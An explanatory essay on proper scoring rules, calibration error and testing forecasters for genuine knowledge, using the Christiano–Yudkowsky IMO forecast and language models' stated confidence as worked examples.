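# Incentives for honest probabilities in AI forecasting and in models' reported confidence

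## How a probability report is scored and when honesty pays best

Probability elicitation means getting a person or an AI system to state, as a number, how likely they think something is. For example, a meteorologist might give rain a 30% chance, or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) might answer a question and add that it is 80% sure. Once the outcome is known, a formula can turn the stated number and the outcome into a score. Money, prizes, reputation or, for a model, further training may depend on that score. Since about 1950, meteorologists, statisticians and economists have studied whether different formulas give forecasters a reason to state what they believe or something else.

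A scoring formula can give forecasters an incentive to report the probabilities they believe. Even then, a good score may not show that those beliefs rest on knowledge.

### A forecast of an AI milestone, and a model that is 80% sure

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who write on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how soon AI would master competition mathematics. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

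Christiano then worked out, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, how much credit each of them should get, treating the two forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%. Yudkowsky would get one "bit" if the event happened, and Christiano an eighth of a bit if it did not. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of Christiano's in the first case, and Christiano's about 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's in the second. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very hard about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much either way. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In that 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting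 contests) had given the outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%.

In the second case, the forecaster is a language model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer factual questions from a handful of supplied paragraphs and then state its confidence as a number. They built a set of questions in which a third lacked one of the two relevant paragraphs and another third lacked both, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. If the model names a city and adds "80%", it is forecasting whether its own answer is correct. This is slightly odd, as the researchers note, because the answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it. The 80% makes sense only relative to the model's limited information and computation. It means that among answers for which the model has evidence of about this strength, four in five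 should be right.

### The scores and the measures

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the later outcome into a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A model that says 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if its answer is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every question.

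The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the 80% report earns −0.32 bits if the answer is right and −2.32 if it is wrong. Christiano's "bits of credit" are differences between log scores, which is easy to check:

| Forecast of an AI gold medal | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Log score if it happens | Log score if not |
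|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 | −2.64 | −0.25 |

If the medal is won, both men score badly, but Yudkowsky scores exactly one bit better than Christiano. If it is not won, Christiano scores 0.13 bits better.

One question gives little information about a forecaster, so the remaining measures apply to batches of questions. For example, a hypothetical model answers 100 questions. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right. On the other 40, it reports 60% confidence and gets 24 right.

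The base rate is the overall share of questions on which the answer is right or the event happens. Here it is 69 out of 100.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 70% of the things called 70% likely happen. The model is well calibrated at 60% confidence, where 24 of its 40 answers (60%) are right, and overconfident at 90%, where only 75% are right. Early weather forecasters were also overconfident. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and it rained half the time when forecasters had given rain a chance of 80% or more.

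Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this in one number, the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency across groups of similar reports, weighted by group size. The made-up model has a gap of 15 points on 60 questions and no gap on 40, so its ECE is 0.09. Damani and colleagues found an ECE of 0.53 for a small model they had prompted, but not trained, to state its confidence. The model got 39.7% of the questions right, so if it was overconfident in every group, its average stated confidence was about 93%.

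Discrimination is how well the reports rank right answers above wrong ones, or events that happen above events that do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The made-up model scores only 0.58, because many of its wrong answers also have the 90% label. The small prompted model scored 0.54, so its confidence was nearly useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

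A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but it is very poorly calibrated if many of its answers are wrong. The Brier and log scores depend on both properties.

### Why the obvious rule fails and the squared one works

The linear score is the most natural way to reward a probability report, and it looks fair. It gives forecasters points equal to the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who reports 70% gets 0.7 points if the event happens and 0.3 if it does not.

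Suppose a forecaster believes the event has a 60% chance and reports a probability q. The expected score is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which rises with q. An honest report of 60% therefore earns 0.52 points on average, while a report of 100% earns 0.60. Anyone whose belief is above 50% gets the highest expected score by reporting 100%, and anyone whose belief is below 50% gets it by reporting 0%. Only a forecaster who believes exactly 50% gains nothing by exaggerating. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) reach the same conclusion about the linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperatures, though they grant that it has "intuitive appeal". In a laboratory experiment that Bessler (1989) co-authored, participants who forecast over many periods under a rule with this flaw behaved as the theory predicts, though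 inexperienced participants could miss the best strategy at first.

Brier had seen the practical side of this at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters whose superiors graded them with arbitrary scores were tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system", he wrote, since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that would influence the forecaster in no undesirable way, and for forecasts stated as probabilities he proposed the squared one. (His version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the score used here.)

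The squared score works for the following reason. Let p be the forecaster's belief and q the report. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term, p(1 − p), comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and the forecaster can't change it by reporting a different number. The second term is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero only at q = p. Since lower scores are better, only the honest report gives the best expected score. The forecaster who believes 60% has an expected score of 0.24 when reporting 60% and 0.40 when reporting 100%.

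A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. For example, suppose a rule gives one point when the forecaster put more than 50% on what happened, and half a point when the report was exactly 50%. This rule is proper because a forecaster who believes 60% cannot do better than reporting 60%. But it is not strictly proper, because reporting 51% or 99% would earn the same expected score, so the forecaster has no incentive to choose 60% over those.

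Two years after Brier, I. J. Good proposed the log score in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and linked it to information theory. In 1956, McCarthy characterised all proper rules for events with finitely many outcomes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the rules became a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s, and Savage used them in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later gave the general theorem in its modern form.

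For a yes-or-no event, their theorem can be shown on a graph. With scores oriented so that higher is better, the graph plots the score an honest forecaster expects at each belief from 0 to 1. A rule is strictly proper when this curve is strictly convex, meaning it bends upwards everywhere, and the two possible scores for reporting q are the heights at 0 and 1 of the straight line touching the curve at q. Someone who believes p but reports q then expects a score equal to the height of that line at p. A strictly convex curve lies above this line everywhere except at q, so reporting p gives the highest expected score. The vertical gap between the curve and the line at p is the expected score lost by reporting q instead. Any strictly convex curve produces such a rule, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules.

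For the Brier score, that gap is (p − q)² everywhere on the scale. For the log score, the same difference between belief and report produces a larger gap near the ends of the scale. Someone who believes 50% and says 46% loses about 0.005 bits on average, while someone who believes 5% and says 1% loses about 0.06, some thirteen times as much. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. This unlimited penalty suits uses where wrongly calling something impossible would be a disaster, but it also means that one careless zero can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

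### How little a small lie costs

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Strict propriety doesn't determine how much they lose by reporting a different one, and the expected loss is almost zero when the two probabilities are close.

Suppose an organiser pays $10 × (1 − Brier score) per question. By the formula above, misreporting by 10 percentage points costs the forecaster an average of $10 × 0.1² = 10 cents. Misreporting by 5 points costs an average of 2.5 cents, and misreporting by 30 points costs 90 cents.

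A forecaster who believes 60% and says so receives $8.40 if the event happens and $6.40 if it does not, an average of $7.60. Saying 70% changes the two payments to $9.10 and $5.10, an average of $7.50. Exaggerating therefore lowers the average payment by ten cents, which is small compared with the $2 or $4 that depends on the outcome. The forecaster would need nearly 400 such questions before the average loss from exaggerating stood out from chance by two standard errors. Forecasters would therefore be slow to learn from experience alone that honesty pays better, and any outside motive worth more than ten cents, such as a wish to sound decisive or a reluctance to think harder, can outweigh the incentive.

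The penalty for misreporting grows in proportion to the stakes, so with $1,000 in place of $10, the ten-point misreport costs $10. Switching to another smooth, strictly proper rule still leaves the expected score nearly flat around the honest report, because a smooth curve stays close to its tangent line near the point where they touch. The designer can, however, choose where on the probability scale the curve bends most. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use two rules built for this purpose in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Unlike the Brier score, which spreads its weight evenly, one rule puts most of its weight on errors at low probabilities and the other on errors near 50%.

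### What "incentive" means for a model

A person paid by the Brier score can read the rule, see that honesty pays best, and want the money. None of this automatically applies to a language model, for which "incentive" can mean at least three things, each involving a different mechanism.

In training, the incentive is a reward that changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Turtel and colleagues gave a model a question about a news event whose outcome they already knew, along with information only from before a cutoff date. The model wrote eight separate responses, each ending in a probability. The scoring rule gave each response a reward, and the training program subtracted the average of the eight rewards from each one. It then adjusted the parameters to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

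Suppose a model gives two responses to the same question, one ending in a forecast of 20% and the other in 40%, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64 and −0.36, so the 40% response is 0.14 above the average. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.04 and −0.16, so the 20% response is 0.06 above the average. On any single question, training favours the forecast closer to the outcome, which by itself would teach exaggeration. Over many similar questions, the two effects balance when the event happens 30% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. Training favours 40% if the event happens more often than that, and 20% if it happens less often. This averaging produces honest probabilities without the model needing to have goals or know that a scoring rule exists.

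The training program can also distort the incentives a proper rule creates. Some programs divide the rewards by their spread within each group of responses, which changes the rule's scale from question to question. Another common addition penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Turtel and colleagues left out both so that the scoring rule alone would set the reward.

Much ordinary training does not score a model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues describe the standard reward for models that reason through problems as one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns zero, the same as a wrong answer.

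In selection, developers build several versions of a model, compare their scores on a public leaderboard, and keep the best one. The score doesn't change any version's parameters, but it determines what kind of forecaster people end up using. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* announced that ForecastBench, a leaderboard for models that predict real events, was open to outside submissions. Its main metric since March 2026 is the "Brier Index", which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes as the Brier score converted to a scale from 0 to 100%, where always forecasting 50% earns a score of 50%. This conversion doesn't change the rankings. Meteorologists often use a different conversion, the "skill score", which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting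 and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

The third kind of incentive is a statement of the scoring rule in the prompt. A user can tell a trained model that it will lose points for wrong answers, or that its grade will depend on its Brier score. No payment follows, and the model's parameters don't change. The model may adjust its reports to the rule because it was trained to follow such instructions, or it may report as before. The derivation above shows which report would score best, but we need experiments to find out whether a given model produces it.

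### What the honesty result assumes

Honesty pays best only if the forecaster cares solely about a high expected score, and a prize for finishing first breaks that condition. The forecaster must also be neutral to risk, as *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, states in describing how economists understand these rules. A cautious person paid by the $10 scheme may prefer to say 50% and collect a sure $7.50. The question must also resolve while the forecaster can still collect. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for sharper disagreements than the one about the Olympiad and found none that would be settled, in Christiano's words, "before the end of days". Finally, the report must not affect the outcome, since a forecaster who can influence the event can earn a better score by making the forecast come true.

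If all four assumptions hold, the forecaster reports what it believes, but that belief may be of little use. Brier noted that his score encourages a forecaster with no skill to state the climatological probability, the long-run frequency of rain, on every occasion, which is the honest report for such a forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters, both superforecasters and experts, failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, at least on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, though nothing in that result suggests that they misreported their beliefs.

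The made-up model with the 100 questions has a Brier score of 0.222. If it reported the base rate, 69%, on every question instead, its score would improve to 0.214 and its calibration error would fall to zero, but its reports would be no help in telling a right answer from a wrong one.

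## Theory: why calibrated reports need not show knowledge

Suppose two forecasters answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The event has a true chance of 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the other half. The informed forecaster can tell which questions are which, and reports 90% or 10% accordingly. The base-rate forecaster knows only that about half of these events happen, so she reports 50% every time.

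The informed forecaster and the base-rate forecaster are both perfectly calibrated. If events happen exactly as often as their chances imply, 450 of the 500 events that the informed forecaster called 90% likely will happen, and so will 50 of the 500 that he called 10% likely. Of the 1,000 events that the base-rate forecaster called 50% likely, 500 will happen. Both forecasters therefore have zero expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, is 0.09 for the informed forecaster and 0.25 for the base-rate forecaster.

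A formula that bears the name of the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows where the difference comes from. Put all the questions that received the same report into one group. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared gap between the report and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size. It is zero when calibration is perfect. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, averaged in the same way. It is large when the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups with very different outcome frequencies. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

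The informed forecaster's two groups have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 from the base rate of 0.5, so his resolution is 0.4² = 0.16 and his score is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. The base-rate forecaster has only one group, and its frequency equals the base rate, so her resolution is zero.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, says 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
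| Base rate, always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exaggerator, says 100% or 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hypothetical model, 90% or 60% sure of 100 answers | 0.0135 | 0.0054 | 0.2139 | 0.222 |

The exaggerator in the third row tells the two kinds of question apart as well as the informed forecaster does, but rounds his reports to certainty. His ECE is 0.10, so anyone choosing by ECE would prefer the base-rate forecaster, who always says 50%. For most purposes that would be a mistake, since the exaggerator points to the right outcome nine times in ten and the base-rate forecaster never favors either outcome. The last row shows why the hypothetical model with 100 answers would have scored better by always reporting its base rate of 69%. Its overconfidence worsened its score by 0.0135, while its weak sorting of right answers from wrong ones improved it by only 0.0054.

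A low Brier score does not prove knowledge either. On a set of questions where 95% of the events happen, someone who says 95% every time scores 0.0475, which is better than the informed forecaster's 0.09 on his harder set. The score is informative only when compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate on the same questions.

### Rewards for hiding what one knows

The base-rate forecaster honestly reports her belief of 50%, but a reward for low calibration error would give the informed forecaster a reason to imitate her. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true chances lie anywhere between one third and two thirds, so a forecaster who reports them truthfully practically never repeats a number. Each report then forms a group of one, in which the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, at least a third away from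 the report. The truthful forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 0.33, and about 0.48 on average. If she instead said 50% every time, all her reports would form one group, and her ECE over 1,000 questions would be only about 0.013, all of it due to chance.

In practice, people who compute ECE group similar reports, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Each group adds the size of its gap to the total, whether its reports were too high or too low. If a forecaster replaces every report with the average of them all, the groups merge and gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the total can fall but never rise. Hartline and colleagues prove that the same is true of the other standard calibration measures, for every possible set of reports and outcomes. A doctor whose hospital graded her tumour forecasts this way would have a reason to report something other than her real assessment.

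They then constructed a measure that removes the temptation, the "averaged two-bin calibration error". A boundary between 0 and 1 splits the questions into two groups, those with reports below it and those with reports at or above it. Each group's error is the sum of its reports minus the number of its events that happened. The measure is the sum of the two squared errors, divided by the square of the total number of questions and averaged over all possible boundaries.

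Honesty does best here because a forecaster can't influence the part of the score that comes from luck. Even if every report equals the true chance p, the number of events in a group will differ somewhat from the sum of the reports. For independent questions, the expected square for a group is the squared difference between the sum of the reports and the sum of the true chances, plus the sum of p(1 − p) over the questions in the group. Added over both groups, the p(1 − p) terms have the same total however the questions are grouped. Reports can therefore change only the squared differences, which honest reports reduce to zero. The conventional squared version of ECE divides each group's square by the group's size. The luck term then grows with the number of groups, so a forecaster can shrink it by giving the same report for every question.

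A truthful calibration measure still measures only calibration. If the 1,000 questions were a random draw from the two kinds in the opening example, the informed forecaster's expected error on the two-bin measure would be 0.00009 and the base-rate forecaster's 0.00025, and both would approach zero as the number of questions grew. Researchers require a calibration measure to approach zero in large samples for a calibrated forecaster ("completeness") but not for a miscalibrated one ("soundness"). The Brier score is truthful but isn't complete, because the informed forecaster's score stays at 0.09 however many questions he answers.

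Forecasters who answer one question at a time, and learn each outcome before the next, have more scope to manipulate their calibration scores. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of events in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen and one that certainly will. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Heads rarely come up exactly half the time, so her ECE usually ends slightly above zero.

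A strategic forecaster also opens each block with 50%. If the coin lands heads, he says 50% again on the second question, knowing that the event will not happen. If it lands tails, he says 50% on the third question instead, knowing that the event will happen. Every block then adds one success and one failure to his 50% reports, and his ECE is exactly zero. But in every block he has reported 50% for an event whose outcome he knew, which doubles his Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

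Haghtalab and colleagues counter this strategy by computing a smoothed calibration error on a random subset of the questions. The forecaster does not know which of his past deviations will count, so he cannot reliably offset them. Honest reporting then gives an error within a constant factor of the lowest he could achieve.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure for sequential forecasts can be complete, sound and exactly truthful at once, even when the outcomes are independent. Their simplest case has a long run of fair coin flips followed by an equally long run of events that are certain to happen. Very rarely, every flip comes up tails. An honest forecaster then switches to 100% for the certain events, so all her 50% reports are for events that didn't happen. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% will have equal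 numbers of failures and successes at 50%, which looks like perfect calibration. If the runs are long enough, a complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the questions must give the second record a better score. A longer argument covers measures that take order into account.

The incentive to misreport matters little in practice. With twenty flips, it arises in about one in a million sequences. Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound calibration measures under which the possible relative gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the number of questions grows. Rewarding calibration can therefore leave forecasters almost no reason to misreport, but a forecaster who knows nothing could still earn the reward.

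### Passing a test without knowledge

The base-rate forecaster has to know the base rate, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. Their method of choosing reports partly at random becomes calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent chooses day by day after seeing all the earlier reports.

The randomness is essential because an opponent who knew a fixed forecasting rule could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The forecasts would then never match the frequencies.

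Later proofs are simpler, and one needs little more than a running tally. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as multiples of 10%. For each number, she tracks how many events have happened on the days she used it, minus how many the number implied. A surplus means the number has been too low, and a deficit means it has been too high. 0% can never have been too high, and 100% can never have been too low. So either some number has been exactly right, and she can use it again, or there are two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has a surplus and the upper one has a deficit.

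Suppose a forecaster's 40% forecasts have a surplus of three events, meaning three more happened than the forecasts implied, and her 50% forecasts have a deficit of two. She then reports 40% with probability 2/5 and 50% with probability 3/5. If the event happens, the surplus grows if she said 40%, and the deficit shrinks if she said 50%. If it doesn't happen, the surplus shrinks or the deficit grows. In either case, the expected increase in one imbalance nearly cancels the expected reduction in the other, when each is weighted by the size of the imbalance. An opponent who has to choose the outcome before seeing her random choice therefore can't make the imbalances large. The cancellation is more exact when the allowed forecasts are closer together.

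The procedure uses no data on clouds, air pressure or anything else that bears on tomorrow's weather. Given the 1,000 questions of the opening example in random order, it would settle near 50%, like the base-rate forecaster. It is fairly slow, since cutting the average calibration error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many days at the rate Haghtalab and colleagues give for Foster and Vohra's algorithm. Still, *Calibeating*, a later paper, concludes that the result casts some doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

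A forecaster can pass most other tests without knowledge too, as Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) restates the result. Suppose a test uses a finite number of successive forecasts and their outcomes, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes it 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing can choose forecasts at random in a way that also passes practically 95% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are.

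The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent who picks the process that generates the outcomes. If the opponent had to reveal the process first, the forecaster could forecast from it and pass 95% of the time. This holds even if the opponent picks among several processes by lottery, because a lottery over processes is itself a process with its own probabilities. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in such a game as long as both players may randomise, so some random way of forecasting must pass about 95% of the time against every process.

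Sandroni and Shmaya acknowledge that arguments of this kind show that a winning strategy exists without showing how to construct one. An easy strategy is known for calibration, but a bluffer might never find one for a more complicated test. The result also depends heavily on requiring the test to pass a knowledgeable forecaster whatever process generates the outcomes, because the bluffer's strategy exploits that requirement.

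### Ways around the impossibility

More data alone are not enough. Shmaya proved in 2008 that an uninformed forecaster can pass any such test of a single forecaster, even with an infinitely long record, except for tests so irregular that they fall outside standard probability theory.

Knowing something about the process in advance can help the tester. Suppose she knows that the outcomes are flips of one coin with an unknown bias. She can require the expert to name a single probability on the first day, repeat it every day after, and match the long-run frequency. An expert who knows the bias will pass, while a bluffer has to guess it. Sandroni and Shmaya study the harder case in which the coin's bias is drawn at random and the expert claims to know the odds of that draw. They find a test that no bluffer can be sure of passing if the record is infinite, but a bluffer can still pass on any finite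 record.

The tester can also ask for more than tomorrow's forecast. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that there are tests ignorant forecasters cannot pass, but that such tests must use predictions conditional on data nobody has seen yet. For example, a tester might ask what the forecaster would predict on Friday if it rained every day until then. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010), the expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. This test works if he can learn his theory's parameters from data, as he could with standard statistical models.

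Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that a tester with prior beliefs can tell informed from uninformed forecasters with high probability, as judged by those beliefs. Her test rejects informed forecasters on processes whose true probabilities she would quickly have learned by herself. That seems a modest loss, because she has little need of an expert for those processes.

Comparing forecasters with each other is the approach closest to everyday practice. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) multiply the probabilities that each of two forecasters gave to what happened and favour the forecaster with the larger product, which is equivalent to comparing their total log scores. If one forecaster knows the truth, the other has no strategy that is sure to win. The minimax argument fails here because the informed forecaster knows which process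 the opponent's lottery has selected, so the lottery is no longer equivalent to a single process. According to *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008), the uninformed forecaster is unlikely to pass this test unless his probabilities are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods.

Feinberg and Stewart propose a different comparison, called cross-calibration. If one economist gives a 40% chance of a rise in unemployment in the same months that another gives 30%, the frequency of rises in those months can't match both forecasts, so at least one economist will fail if they go on disagreeing. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run. An uninformed forecaster tested alongside one who knows them fails for "most" true processes, but "most" is meant in a topological sense and doesn't give the probability of catching an uninformed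 forecaster.

These guarantees need an informed forecaster among the competitors, and a ranking will put somebody first even if every entrant is guessing. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) summarises *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) as showing that two uninformed forecasters, acting independently, can both pass a comparative test even with unlimited data. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of cross-calibration that two uninformed forecasters can pass together only on a small set of outcome sequences. However, this version sometimes fails a forecaster who knows the truth, and it stops working if the uninformed forecasters can coordinate their random choices.

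### Contracts that only an expert would accept

Someone who needs advice could offer terms that deter uninformed forecasters, rather than test forecasts afterwards. For example, an organiser who pays $10 × (1 − Brier score) per question could charge an entry fee of $7.50, which is what a person who always says 50% collects. After the fee, the informed forecaster in the opening example would still expect to earn $1.60 a question, while the base-rate forecaster would expect to earn nothing.

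To keep the base-rate forecaster away, the organiser raises the fee to $7.60. She would now lose ten cents a question, but so would an expert who has studied an event thoroughly and knows that its chance is 50%. The contract pays them the same because both report 50%, even though only the expert's report is based on knowledge of the event.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) proved in *Contracts and uncertainty* that no other payment scheme avoids the difficulty. The main step of the proof starts with a contract that every expert accepts, whatever probability he knows to be correct. A charlatan (an uninformed forecaster who claims to be an expert) may believe that the probability is 40%. She can give the same report as an expert who knows that it is 40%, and she expects the same payment, so she accepts the contract too.

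A charlatan with no particular belief might be so cautious that she signs a contract only if she can expect not to lose under any probability of the event. Olszewski and Sandroni assumed this to make the organiser's task as easy as possible, but the charlatan can still sign because she can randomise her report. In a contract from their paper, someone who reports 0% loses 0.40 if the event happens and gains 1.10 if it does not, and someone who reports 100% faces the reverse. Payments for reports in between are set so that an honest expert expects to gain at least 0.10 whatever the true chance. Any single report exposes the charlatan to an expected loss under some probability. If she flips a coin between 0% and 100%, she expects to gain (1.10 − 0.40)/2 = 0.35 whether the event happens or not. The minimax theorem guarantees that some mixture of reports protects her from an expected loss in every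 contract on which all experts expect a gain. The result extends to contracts over many periods if the payments are bounded.

The proof assumes that an expert might hold any belief, including the charlatan's. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) recounts that Moshe Babaioff and three co-authors showed in 2011 that screening is possible when this assumption fails because certain probabilities are ruled out from the start. In the opening example, if everyone knows that the true chance is either 90% or 10%, no expert ever believes 50%. With an entry fee of $8, the informed forecaster expects to gain $1.10 a question, and the charlatan, whose best estimate is the average, 50%, expects to lose 50 cents.

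Barreras and Riascos add a second forecaster instead. Each receives a small bonus, and the difference between their Brier scores is added to the better forecaster's payment and subtracted from the other's. A forecaster who knows the true chance can't expect to score worse than the other, so his expected payment is positive. An uninformed forecaster who judges the offer by its worst case declines, because the other forecaster might know the true chance. The scheme relies on this extreme caution, and the organiser has to fit the bonus to the range of probabilities the forecaster considers plausible. Two uninformed forecasters who agree to give identical reports would both collect the bonus.

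In the September 2026 version of their paper, Whitmeyer and Zhang redefine expertise. Their expert need not know more than a charlatan when he signs the contract, but unlike the charlatan, he can find out more afterwards. In their example, a specialist and a layman assign the same probabilities to the outcome of a clinical trial, but only the specialist knows how to design and interpret a pilot study.

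Under their contract, the forecaster receives a fee, names the outcome he considers least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs. In their numerical example, a treatment's probability of success is either 3/4 or 1/4, and nobody knows which. A pilot study points to the correct value three times in four. Suppose the fee is 15, the penalty is 32, and the study costs the forecaster 1.

A charlatan who thinks the two possibilities equally likely has a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty, whichever outcome she names, so she expects 15 − 16 = −1 and declines. An expert who starts with the same belief would run the study and name the outcome it points away from. That outcome has a 3/8 chance of occurring: either the study is right and the treatment goes against the odds (3/4 × 1/4), or the study is wrong and the treatment follows the odds (1/4 × 3/4). He expects 15 − 12 − 1 = +2, so he accepts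 the same offer.

But a charlatan who is convinced that the treatment has a 75% chance of success will accept the contract. She will name failure and expect to pay the penalty a quarter of the time, so her expected gain is 15 − 8 = 7. With these amounts, the only charlatans who decline are those who put the chance of success between about 47% and 53%. The contract therefore keeps out people who are aware of their ignorance, who abstain by declining it, but not people who are confident without reason.

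Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if experts accept a contract, some charlatan will too. Any belief an expert might hold, before or after a study, might also be held by a charlatan. If charlatans with every possible belief expected to lose, an expert would expect to lose too, whatever he learned from his study, and he would also have to pay for the study.

The organiser also has to know roughly what the study costs and how much it reveals. In the example, the study cuts the chance of a penalty by 1/8, which is worth 4 to the expert when the penalty is 32. If the study cost 5, an expert at even odds would skip it and decline the offer, as the charlatan does. If the fee and the penalty were doubled, he would study and accept. His expected gain would be 1 (the fee of 30, minus an expected penalty of 24 and the study's cost of 5), while the charlatan would expect to lose 2. This assumes that the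 expert is risk-neutral and can afford a penalty of 64.

### How many questions it takes to see a difference

Even where a contract cannot separate experts from charlatans, a record under a proper scoring rule may show who knows more, though it may have to be very long. Suppose each event in a series has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster knows this and says 60%, while another says 50%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 when an event happens and worse by 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 when it does not, so the average advantage is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 per question.

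The expected lead is 0.01 per question, but luck moves the result on a single question by much more, with a standard deviation of 0.098. Over n independent questions, the expected total lead is 0.01 × n, with a standard error of 0.098 × √n. The expected lead reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when n = (1.96 × 0.098 / 0.01)², or about 370 questions.

Even then, the actual lead has only about an even chance of passing the threshold, because luck is as likely to reduce the lead as to increase it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 750 questions. In about 13% of 100-question sets, the forecaster who knows the true chance will finish behind the one who says 50%.

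Greater knowledge can be detected with far fewer questions. The informed forecaster in the opening example gains 0.16 per question over the base-rate forecaster, and nine questions are enough by the same criterion. If the true chance were 55% rather than 60%, it would take about 1,500 questions.

These numbers apply only to independent questions. If ten forecasts about AI benchmarks all depend on whether one company releases its next model on time, they contain much less information than ten unrelated forecasts. A forecaster with a small real advantage could not have expected it to show on the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 existential-risk tournament.

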